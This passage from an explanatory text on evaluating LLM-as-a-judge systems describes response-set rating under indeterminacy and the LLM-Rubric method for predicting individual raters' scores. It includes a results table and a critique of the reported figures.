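Raters can also record that a dialogue has more than one reasonable verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with response sets, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. Forced choice captures less information when the task is underspecified. With response sets, a rater could mark both "pass" and "fail" for the softened Mara, and a developer could then separate the judge's clear errors from debatable verdicts.

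### Predicting each rater's scores

A developer can model raters individually instead of merging them into one standard. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations in which an assistant answered questions about Microsoft's cloud service. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered nine questions about each conversation, on topics such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to every possible answer.

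A small neural network then learned to turn these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular rater would answer. Each of its layers combines weights that all raters share with adjustments for the individual rater $a$. The first layer is

$$\mathbf{z}_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1;\mathbf{x}]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the judge's probabilities, $W_1$ the shared weights and $W_1^a$ the rater's adjustments. The function $\sigma$ lets the network learn relationships that aren't straight lines. After a second layer of the same kind, the network gives a probability for each score the rater might choose, and the average of those scores is the prediction. One rater might care mostly about citations and another about brevity, and a third might simply never give the top score.

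The training data consisted of 741 ratings by 24 raters of 250 synthetic conversations. Hashemi and colleagues then tested the network on 223 real conversations with 13 of the same raters. On a scale from 1 to 4, these were the results for overall satisfaction:

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average rating | 0.82 | none |
| The judge's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
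| LLM-Rubric without individual adjustments | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The judge's own score was less accurate than a constant guess. Its answers to the narrower questions still contained useful information, and the individual adjustments improved the predictions more than any other part of the design.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the halved error and the correlation of 0.35 can't both describe the same set of ratings. Halving the typical error means explaining about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 allows for at most 12%.

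To measure groundedness, a developer could replace the nine questions with ones about Mara's age, career, manner and phone call. The network could then learn which raters forgive a moment of warmth, and the developer could average its predictions over the whole panel. But if the judge gives the near miss and the grounded reply the same probabilities on every question, the network will predict the same rating for both. The network also needs past ratings from each rater whose scores it predicts, and Hashemi and colleagues tested it only on conversations about the same subject as its training data. Developers would still need new human labels for a new generator with different faults.
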